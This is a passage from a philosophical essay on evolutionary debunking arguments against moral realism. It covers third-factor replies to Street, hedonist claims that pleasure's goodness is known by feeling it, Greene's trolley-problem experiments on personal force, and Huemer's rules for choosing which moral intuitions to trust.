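In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune uses this idea to defend realism against Street's dilemma, in which realists must accept either a lucky match between evolved beliefs and truths about value or an implausible ability to detect those truths. He argues that the beliefs could match the truths without luck or such an ability, but he starts from an assumption that he doesn't try to prove.

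1. Pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, and pain is usually bad for the person who suffers it.
2. Ancestors who enjoyed things that helped them survive and reproduce, such as nourishing food, sex and their children's welfare, pursued those things more vigorously. They left more descendants, who inherited the same pleasures.
3. People tend to judge that the things they enjoy are good.
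4. So many of the things that selection led people to judge good are pleasant, and are therefore usually good.

Skarsaune uses "good for the person" to mean that the person has a reason to seek the pleasure. He does not assume that anyone else has a reason to provide it.

Our ancestors did not have to perceive value for this to work. If selection had made people enjoy bitter leaves instead of sugar, they would have believed, correctly, that eating bitter leaves was good for them. On Skarsaune's account, pleasure is good, and selection determined only which things people find pleasant. He calls this a pre-established harmony, a phrase from the philosopher Leibniz, who compared mind and body to two clocks that agree because their maker set them to the same time.

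The argument greatly reduces the coincidence that realists have to accept. Ten independent guesses about value would almost certainly not all be right. But suppose people enjoy ten activities and therefore believe that each one is good. If pleasure is always good, all ten beliefs are true. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that pleasure is always good should think there is at least an even chance that all ten beliefs are true.

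Skarsaune also considers what follows if his assumption is false. People would be wrong to think that they have more reason to eat food they like than food they dislike, that army cooks should try to make meals tasty, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic. A large share of ordinary beliefs would be false, because so many depend on the value of pleasure and pain. Realists would have to admit this, and he thinks they should, since "it is not an objection to a map that it fits the terrain".

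He is right that this admission does realists no harm, but it leaves them without a reason to think that pleasure is good. Similarly, a hiker who learns that her map is accurate if the survey office printed it, and worthless otherwise, can't tell whether to trust it until she knows who printed it.

Selection also shaped some values in ways that don't seem to involve pleasure and pain. Street's examples are the tendencies to repay good with good and ill with ill, to admire altruism, and to treat outsiders worse than one's own group. Skarsaune thinks these tendencies are weaker. Christian ethics rejects repaying ill with ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject favouring their own group, whereas hardly anyone can stop believing that it is bad to starve. He accepts that this part of his argument is less conclusive. Christians have been urging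 each other not to retaliate for two thousand years, which suggests that the urge to repay ill with ill is not weak.

Street anticipated an argument of this kind about pain. She says that a sensation is a pain only if the creature that has it takes it as a reason to make it stop. If so, the badness of pain depends on an attitude, and realists can't use it as an example of value that doesn't. Skarsaune replies that she fails to distinguish several states of mind: disliking a sensation, being moved to stop it, believing that one has a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. An animal with no concept of a reason can still be in pain, so pain requires no beliefs about reasons or value. It may well require dislike, but this is consistent with the views of realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel, who said that value is independent of what people believe about value but never that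 it is independent of what they like and dislike. On this view, someone in agony who sincerely says that his agony isn't bad is usually mistaken.

This seems a fair account of what most realists mean, and it helps clarify the ice cream case. Whether ice cream is good for someone depends on her response to it, as does whether it is "yummy", but whether pleasure is good for her does not depend on anyone's opinion.

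### Starting from survival or from rights

Skarsaune's argument is a third-factor explanation because the pleasantness of an activity explains both why people think it is good and why it is good. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, credits Robert Nozick with publishing the first such reply to an argument like Street's, in 1981. Suppose a father thinks he ought to pull his daughter out of a river. The fact that pulling her out will keep her alive explains both why beliefs like his helped people leave descendants and, on most moral views, why he ought to do it.

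Berker says Street missed this possibility because she used "tracking" in two senses. She showed that it is implausible that people's ancestors left more descendants because their judgments about value were true. She then concluded that selection could not have led people towards true judgments at all. But selection could have favoured the father's belief because it saved children, and the belief could be true for the same reason.

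The philosopher David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the hardest problem for realists is to explain why people's beliefs about value correlate with truths independent of those beliefs. Skarsaune notes that Enoch assumes survival is good. Selection led people to value things that helped their ancestors survive, so their values tend to align with something good.

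If the value of ice cream lies in helping us survive, a liking for sugar was a good guide to it while sugar was scarce, but is a bad guide for someone whose diet is making him ill. If the value lies in pleasure, the liking still guides him to something good, although the illness may outweigh the pleasure.

Selection favours survival only as far as it helps reproduction, and Enoch's version also has to allow for this. Pacific salmon exhaust themselves swimming upriver to breed, and then die. If salmon could think about value, they would presumably approve of this and value breeding over survival. Enoch could assume instead that reproduction is good, but far fewer people find that obvious.

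Erik Wielenberg starts from the mental abilities people need to have moral beliefs. In his view, as summarised in Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, selection favoured certain abilities, such as reason, because they were useful. He says that if rights exist at all, having certain mental abilities is enough to give a being rights. Carrier, a critic, quotes the underlying principle that any being that can reason, suffer, be happy, choose between right and wrong and set itself goals has rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness.

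A woman who believes that she has rights must be able to reason and to think about right and wrong. If Wielenberg's principle is true, these abilities, together with others that people normally have, give her the rights she believes in. Her belief is then a little like the belief that she can think, which nobody can hold falsely, because believing is a way of thinking.

The explanation works much better for beliefs about one's own rights than for beliefs about other people's. A man who thinks that only his clan has rights is correct about himself and his clan but, by Wielenberg's principle, wrong about everyone else, even though he used the same abilities to form all these beliefs.

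### Using one value to defend the others

Skarsaune, Enoch and Wielenberg each assume a truth about value or rights and use it to defend other beliefs of the same kind. Street replies that selection could also explain why the assumption seems obvious. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a philosophy seminar, describes this as running her argument again "one level up". If selection made people think that pleasure is good whether or not it is, they can't use that thought to show that selection gave them accurate beliefs about value. Street calls third-factor explanations "trivially question-begging". She compares the realist to a woman whose only reason for believing she has won a lottery is that she entered it.

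The same reasoning would also vindicate beliefs that hardly anyone accepts. A believer in objective tastiness could assume that foods rich in energy are usually good in themselves. Because selection made people like such foods, their liking would tend to pick out foods that are good in themselves, including ice cream. Koon's aliens could assume that it is wrong to enter any place that once damaged their ancestors' eggs and sperm. Darwin's bee-like people could assume that everyone has a duty to do whatever helps the hive, and so conclude that the sisters who kill their brothers are right about their duty. They would probably find their assumption as obvious as we find the goodness of pleasure.

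A third-factor explanation is therefore no evidence for the assumption it starts from. Philosophers call it bootstrapping when someone uses a source of information to confirm its own reliability. Suppose a driver wonders whether her fuel gauge works. She reads the gauge, concludes that the tank is half full, and notes that the reading was correct. She could do this a hundred times without learning whether the gauge works.

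Realists can answer, as Dogramaci does, that people defend perception in much the same way. Street sees a difference, which she illustrates with two arguments. In the first, a man looks round a room, reports seeing six chairs, a laptop and a table, adds that evolution gave him the ability to see them, and concludes that his eyesight is reliable. Street thinks this gives him no reason to trust his eyes. In the second, he points out that people can bump into objects, eat them or be eaten by them, so ancestors who detected objects accurately left more descendants. She thinks this argument is also circular, but that it gives him some reason to trust his senses. She thinks third-factor explanations resemble the first argument.

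*Applications in Metaethics* disagrees on both points. Third-factor explanations, like the argument about bumping into objects and being eaten, combine several claims to explain why an ability is reliable. The handout also denies that even an explanation of this kind gives anyone a reason to trust the ability. Suppose someone finds a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history. A long story halfway through describes how officials checked such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones. Reading the story would not help someone who wondered whether the book was accurate. The handout concludes that nobody knows how to defend their most basic abilities without relying on them, and that this problem is not specific to beliefs about value.

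Realists can fairly say, then, that they aren't the only ones who argue in a circle. But their circular argument is still easier to make than the one for perception. Someone who replaces crocodiles with unicorns in the story about perception has to explain why nobody has ever been bitten by a unicorn, while replacing pleasure with the good of the hive leaves nothing similar to explain. Realists therefore need a reason to prefer their own starting point, and usually they can say only that it seems true. They would have to set that impression aside under the rule that Koon defends.

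Berker argues that Street's own view is no better protected. Her claim that people's reasons depend on what they value is also a claim about value, and selection may also have influenced the intuitions that support it. Her claim has consequences that many people find harder to accept than the goodness of pleasure. For example, it implies that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture above everything else would have conclusive reason to torture people. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, Street wrote an article arguing that this is less counterintuitive than it seems.

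### Knowing that pleasure is good by feeling it

Some philosophers think people don't need to assume that pleasure is good, because they can tell that it is when they feel it. Most of these philosophers are hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself.

Sharon Rawlette defended a view of this kind in 2016. Carlsmith, a philosopher who rejects the view, reconstructs it roughly like this. A child enjoys hot baths and biscuits, and notices that these experiences have a way of feeling in common. She forms an idea of that feeling, just as she forms an idea of red when she first sees it, and this becomes her idea of goodness. Later she mistakenly applies the idea to things outside her mind, such as a fair decision or a well-kept promise, much as people mistakenly think that redness as they experience it is on the surface of a tomato.

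Rawlette thus agrees with Hume and Blackburn that people project a quality of their own experience onto the world, as when someone says that ice cream is good in itself. But she thinks the experience really has that quality, and that the quality is what "good" means.

If she is right, the belief that pleasure is good meets the requirement that a fact should help explain people's impression of it. Pleasantness clearly helps explain why people think that pleasure is good, and on her view pleasantness and goodness are the same thing. But her view also makes it a contradiction to say that some pleasure is not good in any respect. Many people can ask, without seeming confused, whether there is anything good about the pleasure a torturer takes in his victim's screams. They may decide that there is, but they don't seem to be asking whether the torturer's pleasure is pleasant.

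Sinhababu argues in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* from the reliability of introspection, which here means attending to what an experience is like. If a way of forming beliefs produces 1,000 beliefs and 954 are true, he says, someone who knows nothing else about one of them should be 95.4% confident in it. Introspection has a good record on nonmoral matters, such as whether a sound seems loud. He argues that introspection also leads people to believe that pleasure is good. Galileo had good reason to trust his telescope when it showed moons around Jupiter, because it had already proved accurate about distant things on earth. Sinhababu thinks people have the same kind of reason to trust introspection about value.

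He then argues that no other source of moral beliefs is reliable unless it starts from true moral beliefs. Many societies have thought it right to wipe out their neighbours, and others have thought it wrong, so whatever produced these opinions often leads people into error. He adds that selection favoured moral beliefs for their usefulness. He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, because introspection is the only reliable source and the goodness of pleasure is the only goodness it reveals.

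A good record is a reason for trust only on similar questions. A wine taster who almost always names the grape correctly may have no insight into whether people should spend money on wine or on books. Introspection has a good record on questions about what experiences are like. Sinhababu's argument works only if the goodness of pleasure is also a fact about what an experience is like, which his opponents deny.

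Carlsmith imagines a nihilist, someone who thinks that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that she can't be wrong about how it feels. She denies only that anyone has a reason to pursue it. Nothing she could notice in her experience would refute her, because she and the hedonist agree about what the experience is like.

The objection applies differently to non-naturalist and naturalist realism. Pleasure is part of the natural world, even if consciousness turns out not to be physical, so feeling it doesn't let anyone detect the further goodness that non-naturalists believe in. Carlsmith points out that if this extra goodness belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, people would go on enjoying and praising hot baths. Naturalists such as Rawlette avoid this problem because they don't believe in any extra goodness. But they need a definition that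 identifies goodness with pleasantness, and nobody can learn that the definition is correct by enjoying a bath.

He illustrates this with a story about Phoebe, a physicist with a loving family. She has stated publicly, and in front of a notary, that she never wants to live in an experience machine, which would give her a pleasant but simulated life. Her neighbour Allan, a convinced hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway. Phoebe now has more pleasure and less pain, and her family never notices that a doll has replaced her. Another neighbour, Wendell, sees everything and feels sure that Allan has done something terrible by overriding her refusal.

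Hedonists tell Wendell to trust his belief that the pleasure of his bath is good and to give up his belief that Allan wronged Phoebe. When he asks why, they can say that he experiences the pleasure directly. But he directly experiences only how the bath feels. He needs some other reason to believe that this feeling is good and that Phoebe's refusal doesn't matter in itself.

"Pleasure is good" can also be a weaker or a stronger claim. Nearly everyone accepts that pleasure is welcome when nothing else is at stake. The claim that everybody should seek as much of it as possible, or that nothing else is worth having, is much stronger. Someone eating ice cream can learn what the pleasure is like, but it is hard to see how she could learn from it how much pleasure should count against keeping a promise. Many thoughtful people reject hedonism even though they enjoy pleasure as much as anyone, so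 their disagreement probably doesn't come from not knowing how pleasure feels.

Carlsmith has some sympathy for a related idea. If consciousness is not physical, it is puzzling how people know and talk about it, yet they seem to. Perhaps people know about value in some equally puzzling way. But this would not help hedonists in particular, since Wendell might, in the same way, know that Allan wronged Phoebe.

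### Hating pain and believing that it is bad

The belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad may itself be an easy target for a debunking argument. Kahane thinks that no belief about value has a more obvious evolutionary explanation. Street imagines a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, and such a creature would leave few descendants.

Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, replies that her example concerns what a creature wants, not what it believes. A man who hates the pain of a burn will pull his hand out of the fire, and believing that the pain is bad for him won't make him do it any faster. The belief might even do harm by making him care too much about immediate relief and too little about his children or his own future. Berker similarly asks why selection would have given people judgments about value if a bare urge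 to act would have used fewer resources and worked as well.

The point is good, but it doesn't protect the belief. Bramble sees that his opponents can say people believe pain is bad because they hate it, and hate it because hating it kept their ancestors alive. The belief would then be a by-product of a useful aversion. If that is the whole explanation, people would have believed pain is bad whether or not it was.

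Bramble therefore questions whether people hate pain because hating it was useful. In the usual account, which assumes that injuries hurt, selection favoured creatures that hated being hurt. Bramble suggests instead that the earliest creatures able to feel pain may have hated it before injuries caused it. Creatures that happened to feel pain when something damaged their bodies would then have avoided damage and left more descendants. A realist can explain why the earliest creatures hated pain by saying that pain is bad, and that this is so obvious that even simple creatures can't help responding to it.

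Bramble thinks selection attached an existing hatred to injury, and something partly similar may have happened with taste. Hummingbirds taste sugar with a receptor that originally detected amino acids, so selection may have attached an existing liking to a new food. But the older liking presumably evolved because amino acids were useful to eat, so the fact that a liking or a hatred came first isn't evidence that it was a response to value.

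Bramble admits that the hatred of pain and the link between pain and injury may instead have evolved together. One hated feeling that many kinds of damage could set off would have been more efficient than a separate aversion to each kind. He concedes that this origin would debunk the belief that pain is bad. But he finds this account implausible because it implies that any feeling could have served this purpose, whereas pain seems to deserve our hatred in a way that other feelings don't.

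If a feeling seems to demand a response, that is weak evidence that it merits one. Selection would have favoured such a feeling either way, because a feeling that works as an alarm is most useful if nobody can ignore it. A taste can seem justified in the same way, as when honey seems to a hungry person to deserve to be liked.

Anyone who combines Bramble's reply with the claim that people know the value of pleasure and pain by feeling them faces a further difficulty, which *Out Of Their Depth?* presents as a dilemma. If believing that pain is bad is separate from hating it, an evolutionary explanation of the hatred may leave the belief untouched, but then people can't move straight from "this feels bad" to "this is bad". If the belief and the hatred are the same, people can make that move, but whatever debunks the hatred also debunks the belief.

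### Reaching fairness and rights

Someone who knew that pleasure is good would still have to settle most moral questions in some other way. Suppose a mother has a tub of ice cream and two sons. The elder would get 10 units of pleasure from the whole tub, and each boy would get 4 from half. Skarsaune's assumption implies that each boy has a reason to want the ice cream, but it doesn't imply any particular way for their mother to divide it.

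Sinhababu agrees that introspection doesn't reveal which actions are right or which traits are virtues. He addresses those questions by defining moral words in terms of how everyone ought to feel. Good events, for instance, are those that should please everybody, and wrong actions are those that should displease everybody. He combines these definitions with the claim that only pleasure is good to reach utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible. On this view, if nothing else were at stake, the mother should give the whole tub to her elder son, since 10 is more than 8.

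The younger boy will say that this isn't fair. On Sinhababu's view, his complaint has no weight of its own, because an unreliable process produced it. But a parent may be as sure that the boy has a point as she is that pleasure is good. She may take this as a reason to doubt the argument rather than the complaint.

Third-factor explanations can cover more than pleasure if realists are willing to assume more. *Applications in Metaethics* suggests that realists deal with moral beliefs group by group. They can accept that selection misled people into some beliefs, such as the handout's example that incest is wrong in itself. They can use a third-factor explanation for the belief that pain is something to avoid, and trace other beliefs to a general ability to reason. For fairness, they might assume that people ought to divide things in ways everyone has reason to accept, and point out that groups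 that did so cooperated better. For rights, they might adopt Wielenberg's principle.

Each of these assumptions adds another way realists could be wrong. Someone who is 80% sure of each of three assumptions, about pleasure, fairness and rights, and who thinks they are independent, should be only about 51% sure that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Realists can avoid this by deriving fairness and rights from pleasure alone, but then the mother has a reason to share the ice cream equally only when doing so produces more pleasure.

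## Whether reasoning can tell reliable intuitions from unreliable ones

A man who loves ice cream learns from his doctor that his blood sugar is too high. He starts eating less ice cream, though he likes it as much as before. Doctors can measure blood sugar and track what happens to people who eat a lot of sugar without asking anyone how food tastes. Nutrition therefore gives people a standard independent of taste for deciding when to ignore a craving for sweets. If ethics had a comparable standard, people could use it to decide which moral intuitions to trust.

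In *The New Science of Morality*, a talk replying to Haidt's comparison of moral feelings with taste receptors, Greene compares the mind to a camera. A camera's automatic settings are quick and work well in the situations the manufacturer expected. The manual mode is slow and easy to misuse but can cope with unusual situations. Greene thinks the immediate appeal of sweet, fatty food is like an automatic setting, and deciding to skip dessert for the sake of one's weight is like using the manual mode.

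His evidence includes an experiment that Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin published in 1999, which the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Heart and Mind in Conflict* summarises. People chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad while trying to remember a number. Of those remembering seven digits, 63% chose the cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. The longer number presumably left people less able to think about the consequences of eating cake. The effect was strongest among people who scored as impulsive on a personality test. When the researchers showed photographs instead of real food, the length of the number made no difference, perhaps because photographs are less tempting.

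The experiment suggests that thinking can change what people choose, but not that it leads them to choose correctly. For example, a healthy woman at her own birthday party may think carefully and choose the cake.

Facts about nutrition give a man with high blood sugar a reason to eat less ice cream only if he also cares about staying well. He then overrules one thing he wants for the sake of another. Facts about cooperation could correct moral feelings in a similar way, but only for someone who already cares about cooperation. Philosophers who want to correct moral intuitions have mostly looked instead for intuitions that depend on something nobody thinks is morally important.

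### Pushing a man off a footbridge

Their main example is a pair of imaginary cases. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by hitting a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Greene says that about 90% of people find this acceptable. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In one version that Greene tested, only about 30% approved. Philosophers are also reluctant to push. Of the 1,740 respondents to PhilPeople's survey question *Footbridge* (2020), 22% favoured pushing the man and 56% favoured not pushing him.

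Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer, who are both utilitarians, think people should distrust their reaction to the footbridge. *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May, 2019) describes their reasoning. Singer and Greene hold that automatic emotional reactions produce many of the beliefs that support deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. They think the elaborate theories philosophers use to justify these beliefs are rationalisations. Greene illustrates rationalisation with an experiment in which people chose between identical pairs of tights. People tended to prefer those on the right, but explained their choice by the knit or the elasticity.

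In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) wrote four versions of the footbridge case to find out what people react to in it. Each participant read one version, in which a bystander could send a workman with a heavy backpack onto the tracks, and rated how acceptable this would be on a nine-point scale.

| What Joe does | People asked | Joe is near the man | Joe touches him | Joe's muscles supply the force |
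|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 154 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pushes him with a pole | 72 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 160 | Yes | No | No |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | 82 | No | No | No |

Neither moving the switch further away nor pushing with a pole instead of hands significantly changed the ratings. But people rated pushing with the pole 0.40 standard deviations less acceptable than using the nearby switch. Greene and colleagues call the factor that mattered "personal force", meaning that the killer's own muscles supply the force that hits the victim. In his talk, Greene says approval rises from about 30% when Joe pushes the man to about 60% when Joe uses a trapdoor.

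Greene thinks giving moral weight to personal force is hard to defend. If a friend called from the footbridge to ask whether he should send the man onto the tracks, nobody would say it depends on whether he would use his hands or a switch.

Some participants may have disapproved only because they doubted that a man's body could stop a trolley. The researchers therefore asked people what they thought would really happen and adjusted the results for their answers. Greene (2010) reports in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* that this reduced the difference between ratings of the original switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%.

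Personal force does not fully explain why people object to pushing. In these rough percentages, replacing the push with a trapdoor raises approval by 30 points, but approval of turning the trolley is another 30 points higher. The researchers also asked 91 people about a man who throws a passenger out of an overloaded speedboat to rescue five swimmers. On a scale where 1 meant "forbidden" and 4 meant "permissible", the average rating was 2.28 when he pushed the passenger by hand and 2.33 when he used an oar. It rose to 3.3, still below "permissible", when he accelerated so that the passenger fell out.

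The effect of personal force also depends on whether the killer uses it on the victim deliberately. In another experiment, Joe had to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch in time. People thought it was worse if he pushed a man out of his way than if he ran into the man and knocked him off. Greene and colleagues found that personal force made people judge Joe's action more harshly only when he harmed the man as a means to his goal, not when the harm was a side effect. Few philosophers think muscular force matters in itself, but many think it matters whether someone harms a person as a means. In *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), Greene suggests that even this distinction may reflect the mind's limitations instead of a moral truth. He also accepts that his account is incomplete. For example, it doesn't explain why people are averse to firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling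 a trigger is more like using a switch than like pushing.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, Bago and a large international team later repeated these experiments on a much larger scale, with 27,502 people in 45 countries. They excluded 80.6% of the participants from the main analysis, many because they already knew the trolley problem. With or without these exclusions, personal force made killing the man less acceptable in all three groups of countries, which the researchers call Western, Southern and Eastern. In the main analysis, the evidence that personal force matters more when the harm is deliberate was strong in the Western group but inconclusive in the other two.

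The reaction to personal force is therefore not just a product of American culture. But that doesn't settle whether the reaction is a mistake, since people everywhere also like sweet food.

### How a moral conclusion gets in

Berker, who earlier defended realists against Street, objects that the science adds nothing to Greene's moral argument. Greene has to assume that personal force is morally irrelevant to conclude from the experiments that people should distrust their reaction, and this assumption is itself a moral intuition. Berker thinks that once Greene relies on such intuitions, they "render the neuroscientific results irrelevant to the overall argument".

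Greene agrees that he needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science useless. He points to research that found that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. To conclude from this that some of the decisions are unfair, we must also assume that race ought to make no difference. But someone who already believes that still needs research to find out whether race affects the decisions.

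This seems a good answer to Berker, but it also shows how the method differs from consulting a nutritionist. A nutritionist can find out whether a food is harming someone without tasting it, whereas Greene uses one moral intuition, that personal force doesn't matter, to criticise another.

It is also unclear which judgment he has discredited. Suppose a woman rates the same ice cream 8 out of 10 from a glass bowl and 5 from a paper cup. The container is influencing her scores, but we can't tell from this which score is closer to what the ice cream deserves. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, make the same point about the trolley cases. People may be too sensitive to personal force when they consider pushing, or not sensitive enough to the killing when they consider the switch.

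If 30% approve of pushing and 60% approve of the trapdoor, then at least 30% of people judge the two cases differently, and if personal force makes no moral difference, they are wrong about one of them. They could fix the inconsistency by approving of both or by condemning both. The argument could therefore weaken support for utilitarianism, because someone who realises that the trapdoor is no better than pushing may decide that the trapdoor is murder too, and may then have doubts about turning the trolley.

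Greene has a broader argument for resolving the conflict in favour of saving more lives. He thinks automatic reactions are trustworthy when evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared people for the situation, as when a child learns not to touch a hot stove, but much less trustworthy about new problems, such as global warming, or about conflicts between groups with different moral intuitions. He thinks people need the manual mode for these, and that it tends to favour utilitarian answers. As evidence, he says that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotion, are four to five times more likely to approve of pushing the man.

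The patients' answers are evidence that emotion helps explain why other people disapprove, but not that this disapproval is mistaken. Similarly, someone who loses the ability to taste bitterness may be more willing to drink something poisonous, but that doesn't make it safe.

Dale and Gawronski also question whether approving of the switch reflects utilitarian reasoning. One person might hit the switch to save five people but not to save one, while another would hit it in either case. Only the first seems to care how many people survive, but both count as utilitarians in the usual experiments. Even someone who counts the lives needs to believe that each life matters and that they matter equally. People can add up the lives in manual mode, but that doesn't explain how they know that the number is what matters.

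### Whether impartial concern survives

The philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer try to identify a moral belief that selection does not explain. They accept Street's view that evolutionary explanations undermine most ordinary moral beliefs, but they exempt the principle, taken from Sidgwick, that people have reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially. Selection seems unlikely to favour parents who thought a stranger's child mattered as much as their own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that evolutionary debunking arguments do not undermine the principle.

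Kahane replies that the principle cannot guide anyone who doesn't know what is good for people. A utilitarian needs to believe that suffering is bad, and evolution easily explains that belief. If this explanation undermines the belief, people may still have reason to promote everyone's good impartially, but they have no idea how to do it. If utilitarians can keep the belief because it seems clearly true on reflection, a mother can defend her special duty to her own children in the same way. Kahane doubts that anyone can use evolutionary arguments against some moral beliefs and not others. In a passage that Kumar and May quote, he says that such arguments, if they work at all, are "bound to lead to a truly radical upheaval" in what people value.

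The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar point in defence of the footbridge intuition. He notes in Econlib's *Evolution and Moral Intuition* that selection strongly favours thinking that life is better than death and happiness better than suffering. Utilitarians who learn this can think about it calmly and remain convinced that happiness is better. Caplan asks why other people can't do the same with their conviction that it is wrong to push an innocent man to his death. He advises people to "calmly review suspect beliefs" and not to dismiss the obvious.

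This is a fair challenge to utilitarians who distrust only other people's intuitions. But the man who feels bound to avenge every insult to his family can also reflect calmly and remain convinced. Remaining convinced is a sign of how firmly someone holds a belief, which selection or upbringing could also explain. Caplan's method needs a way to tell whether someone who finds no mistake on calm reflection has missed one.

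In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) questions whether impartial concern lacks an evolutionary explanation. He thinks existing evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are speculative accounts of how those beliefs could have arisen. If such an account is not enough to undermine a belief, then de Lazari-Radek and Singer haven't undermined the belief in special duties to one's family. If it is enough, then a speculative account of impartial concern undermines that concern too. For example, people who professed concern for everyone may have seemed safer to deal with, and then come to believe what they said. Cofnas thinks such accounts do undermine moral beliefs, because they make it unnecessary to suppose that moral facts exist.

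It seems too demanding to reject a belief whenever someone can imagine another way it might have arisen, since people can imagine such a story for almost any belief. It should also matter how likely the story is. If selection is much more likely to explain devotion to one's children than to explain impartial concern, impartial concern loses less support. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could accept this weaker conclusion, although it would not answer Kahane's point about suffering.

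### Correcting one belief at a time

Kumar and May think that evolutionary and psychological evidence can discredit particular moral beliefs but not morality as a whole. A debunker has to show both that a process is the main cause of the beliefs and that it is a bad guide to right and wrong. Kumar and May argue that it is hard to show both for a large set of beliefs. For example, the order in which someone hears two moral questions is clearly a bad guide to the answers, but in most experiments it changes people's answers only slightly or not at all. Evolution and emotion influence a great many moral beliefs, but it is much less clear that they are bad guides.

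One way to test intuitions is to compare cases that people treat differently and find out why. If jurors would convict a black defendant but acquit a white one on the same evidence, they are not treating like cases alike. Nearly everyone is surer that a defendant's race is irrelevant to his guilt than that any such verdict was correct. This gives us reason to doubt the verdicts without settling whether moral realism is true or where the moral sense came from.

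With juries, we can also find out which verdict was wrong, because others can review the evidence without knowing the defendant's race. Many moral comparisons can't be checked this way. Singer asks people to imagine a child drowning in a shallow pond. Greene, who retells the story, says most people would think a man a monster if he let the child die to save his $2,000 suit, but not if he bought such a suit instead of giving the money to save a child on the other side of the world. Greene suspects that emotions evolved to respond to people nearby.

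Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, sets out the conflict as three claims that most people find plausible:

- It is seriously wrong not to save the drowning child.
- It is not seriously wrong to give nothing to famine relief.
- How conspicuous someone's suffering is does not affect whether others ought to help.

If conspicuousness is all that distinguishes the two cases, at least one of these claims is false. Singer rejects the second. Huemer notes that this seems to commit Singer to saying that people should give away almost everything they own, and that failing to do so is comparable to murder. Many people would find it at least as easy to believe that conspicuousness matters. A sceptic can say that nobody knows which claim to reject.

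### Huemer's rules for choosing intuitions

Huemer is a moral realist who thinks that all justification for moral beliefs comes ultimately from intuitions. He accepts that evolution, culture, emotion and self-interest distort many of them. But he thinks these influences push in directions people can predict, so it is possible to identify the intuitions most likely to be wrong. He proposes four rules:

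- Rely on a large group of intuitions that fit together, not on a single one.
- Avoid intuitions that few people share, or that praise one's own society's customs and condemn other people's.
- Distrust intuitions in favour of behaviour that would have helped people reproduce, especially if they don't fit with other intuitions.
- Distrust intuitions that favour oneself.

Huemer thinks these rules would lead people to reject most conventional sexual morality. Feelings about sex are strong, attitudes to homosexuality and polygamy have varied greatly between societies, and biology may explain some of the attitudes that vary less. He would give little weight to people's reaction when they condemn the brother and sister in Haidt's story but can't say why.

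He most trusts what he calls formal intuitions, which limit how moral judgments can fit together without implying that anything in particular is good or bad. For example, if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first must be better than the third. Neither selection nor culture seems likely to have favoured this belief for its own sake, and nobody gains personally by holding it. People also seem to see why it must be true.

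Formal intuitions can have surprising consequences. Suppose Joe can perform one action that lowers Ann's well-being by 1 unit and raises Ben's by 2, and another that lowers Ben's by 1 and raises Ann's by 2. Many people think some ways of harming a person are wrong even if they benefit someone else slightly more. If both of Joe's actions harm people in these ways, each is wrong. It also seems plausible that if two actions are each wrong, it is wrong to do both. But if Joe does both, Ann and Ben each end up 1 unit better off. Huemer thinks conflicts like this might eventually give people a reason to abandon deontology, though he doesn't claim to have shown that they do.

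The formal principle in this argument is less secure than it looks. Two drugs might each make a patient worse if she took it alone but cure her if she took them together. It would then be wrong to give her either drug alone, but not to give her both. Huemer also considers a more careful principle, that doing both actions is wrong if one is wrong and the other would still be wrong given that Joe does the first. A deontologist can accept this but say that once Joe has helped Ben at Ann's expense, it is no longer wrong to take back half of what Ben gained in order to help Ann. Huemer warns that people often accept a general principle because they have thought only of typical cases, and the formal principle may be an example.

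Formal intuitions are also compatible with very different moralities. Darwin's bee-like people could rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still think that sisters should kill their brothers. To rule this out, Huemer needs intuitions about what is good or right, the kind that evolution and culture are most likely to have influenced.

### Whether moral progress is evidence

In later work, Huemer argued that history supports moral realism. Many societies once accepted slavery and other practices that people now condemn, and over time very different cultures have moved towards liberal values. According to Cofnas, Huemer calls this moral progress and thinks the best explanation is that people have come to recognise that liberalism is objectively correct. Huemer thinks evolutionary debunking arguments cannot explain this progress.

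Cofnas offers two other explanations. One is that many people adopt liberal values because they benefit from them. A farm worker who would have been a serf under the old rules has an obvious interest in equal rights. The other is that richer and more advanced societies are better at suppressing violence and make it easier for people to empathise with each other. Cofnas thinks evolution can explain away beliefs based on empathy too, so he doesn't count their spread as a sign that people are discovering moral truths.

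Ice cream has also spread to most of the world. A shared liking for sugar and fat, together with trade and refrigeration, explains this well enough without assuming that people are gradually discovering that ice cream is good in itself. Suppose a realist thinks liberal values had a 90% chance of spreading if they are objectively correct. If self-interest and prosperity gave them a 75% chance even if they are not, the likelihood ratio is only 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, so someone who began with even odds should be about 55% confident that they are. These numbers are invented, and a realist might reasonably think 75% is too high.

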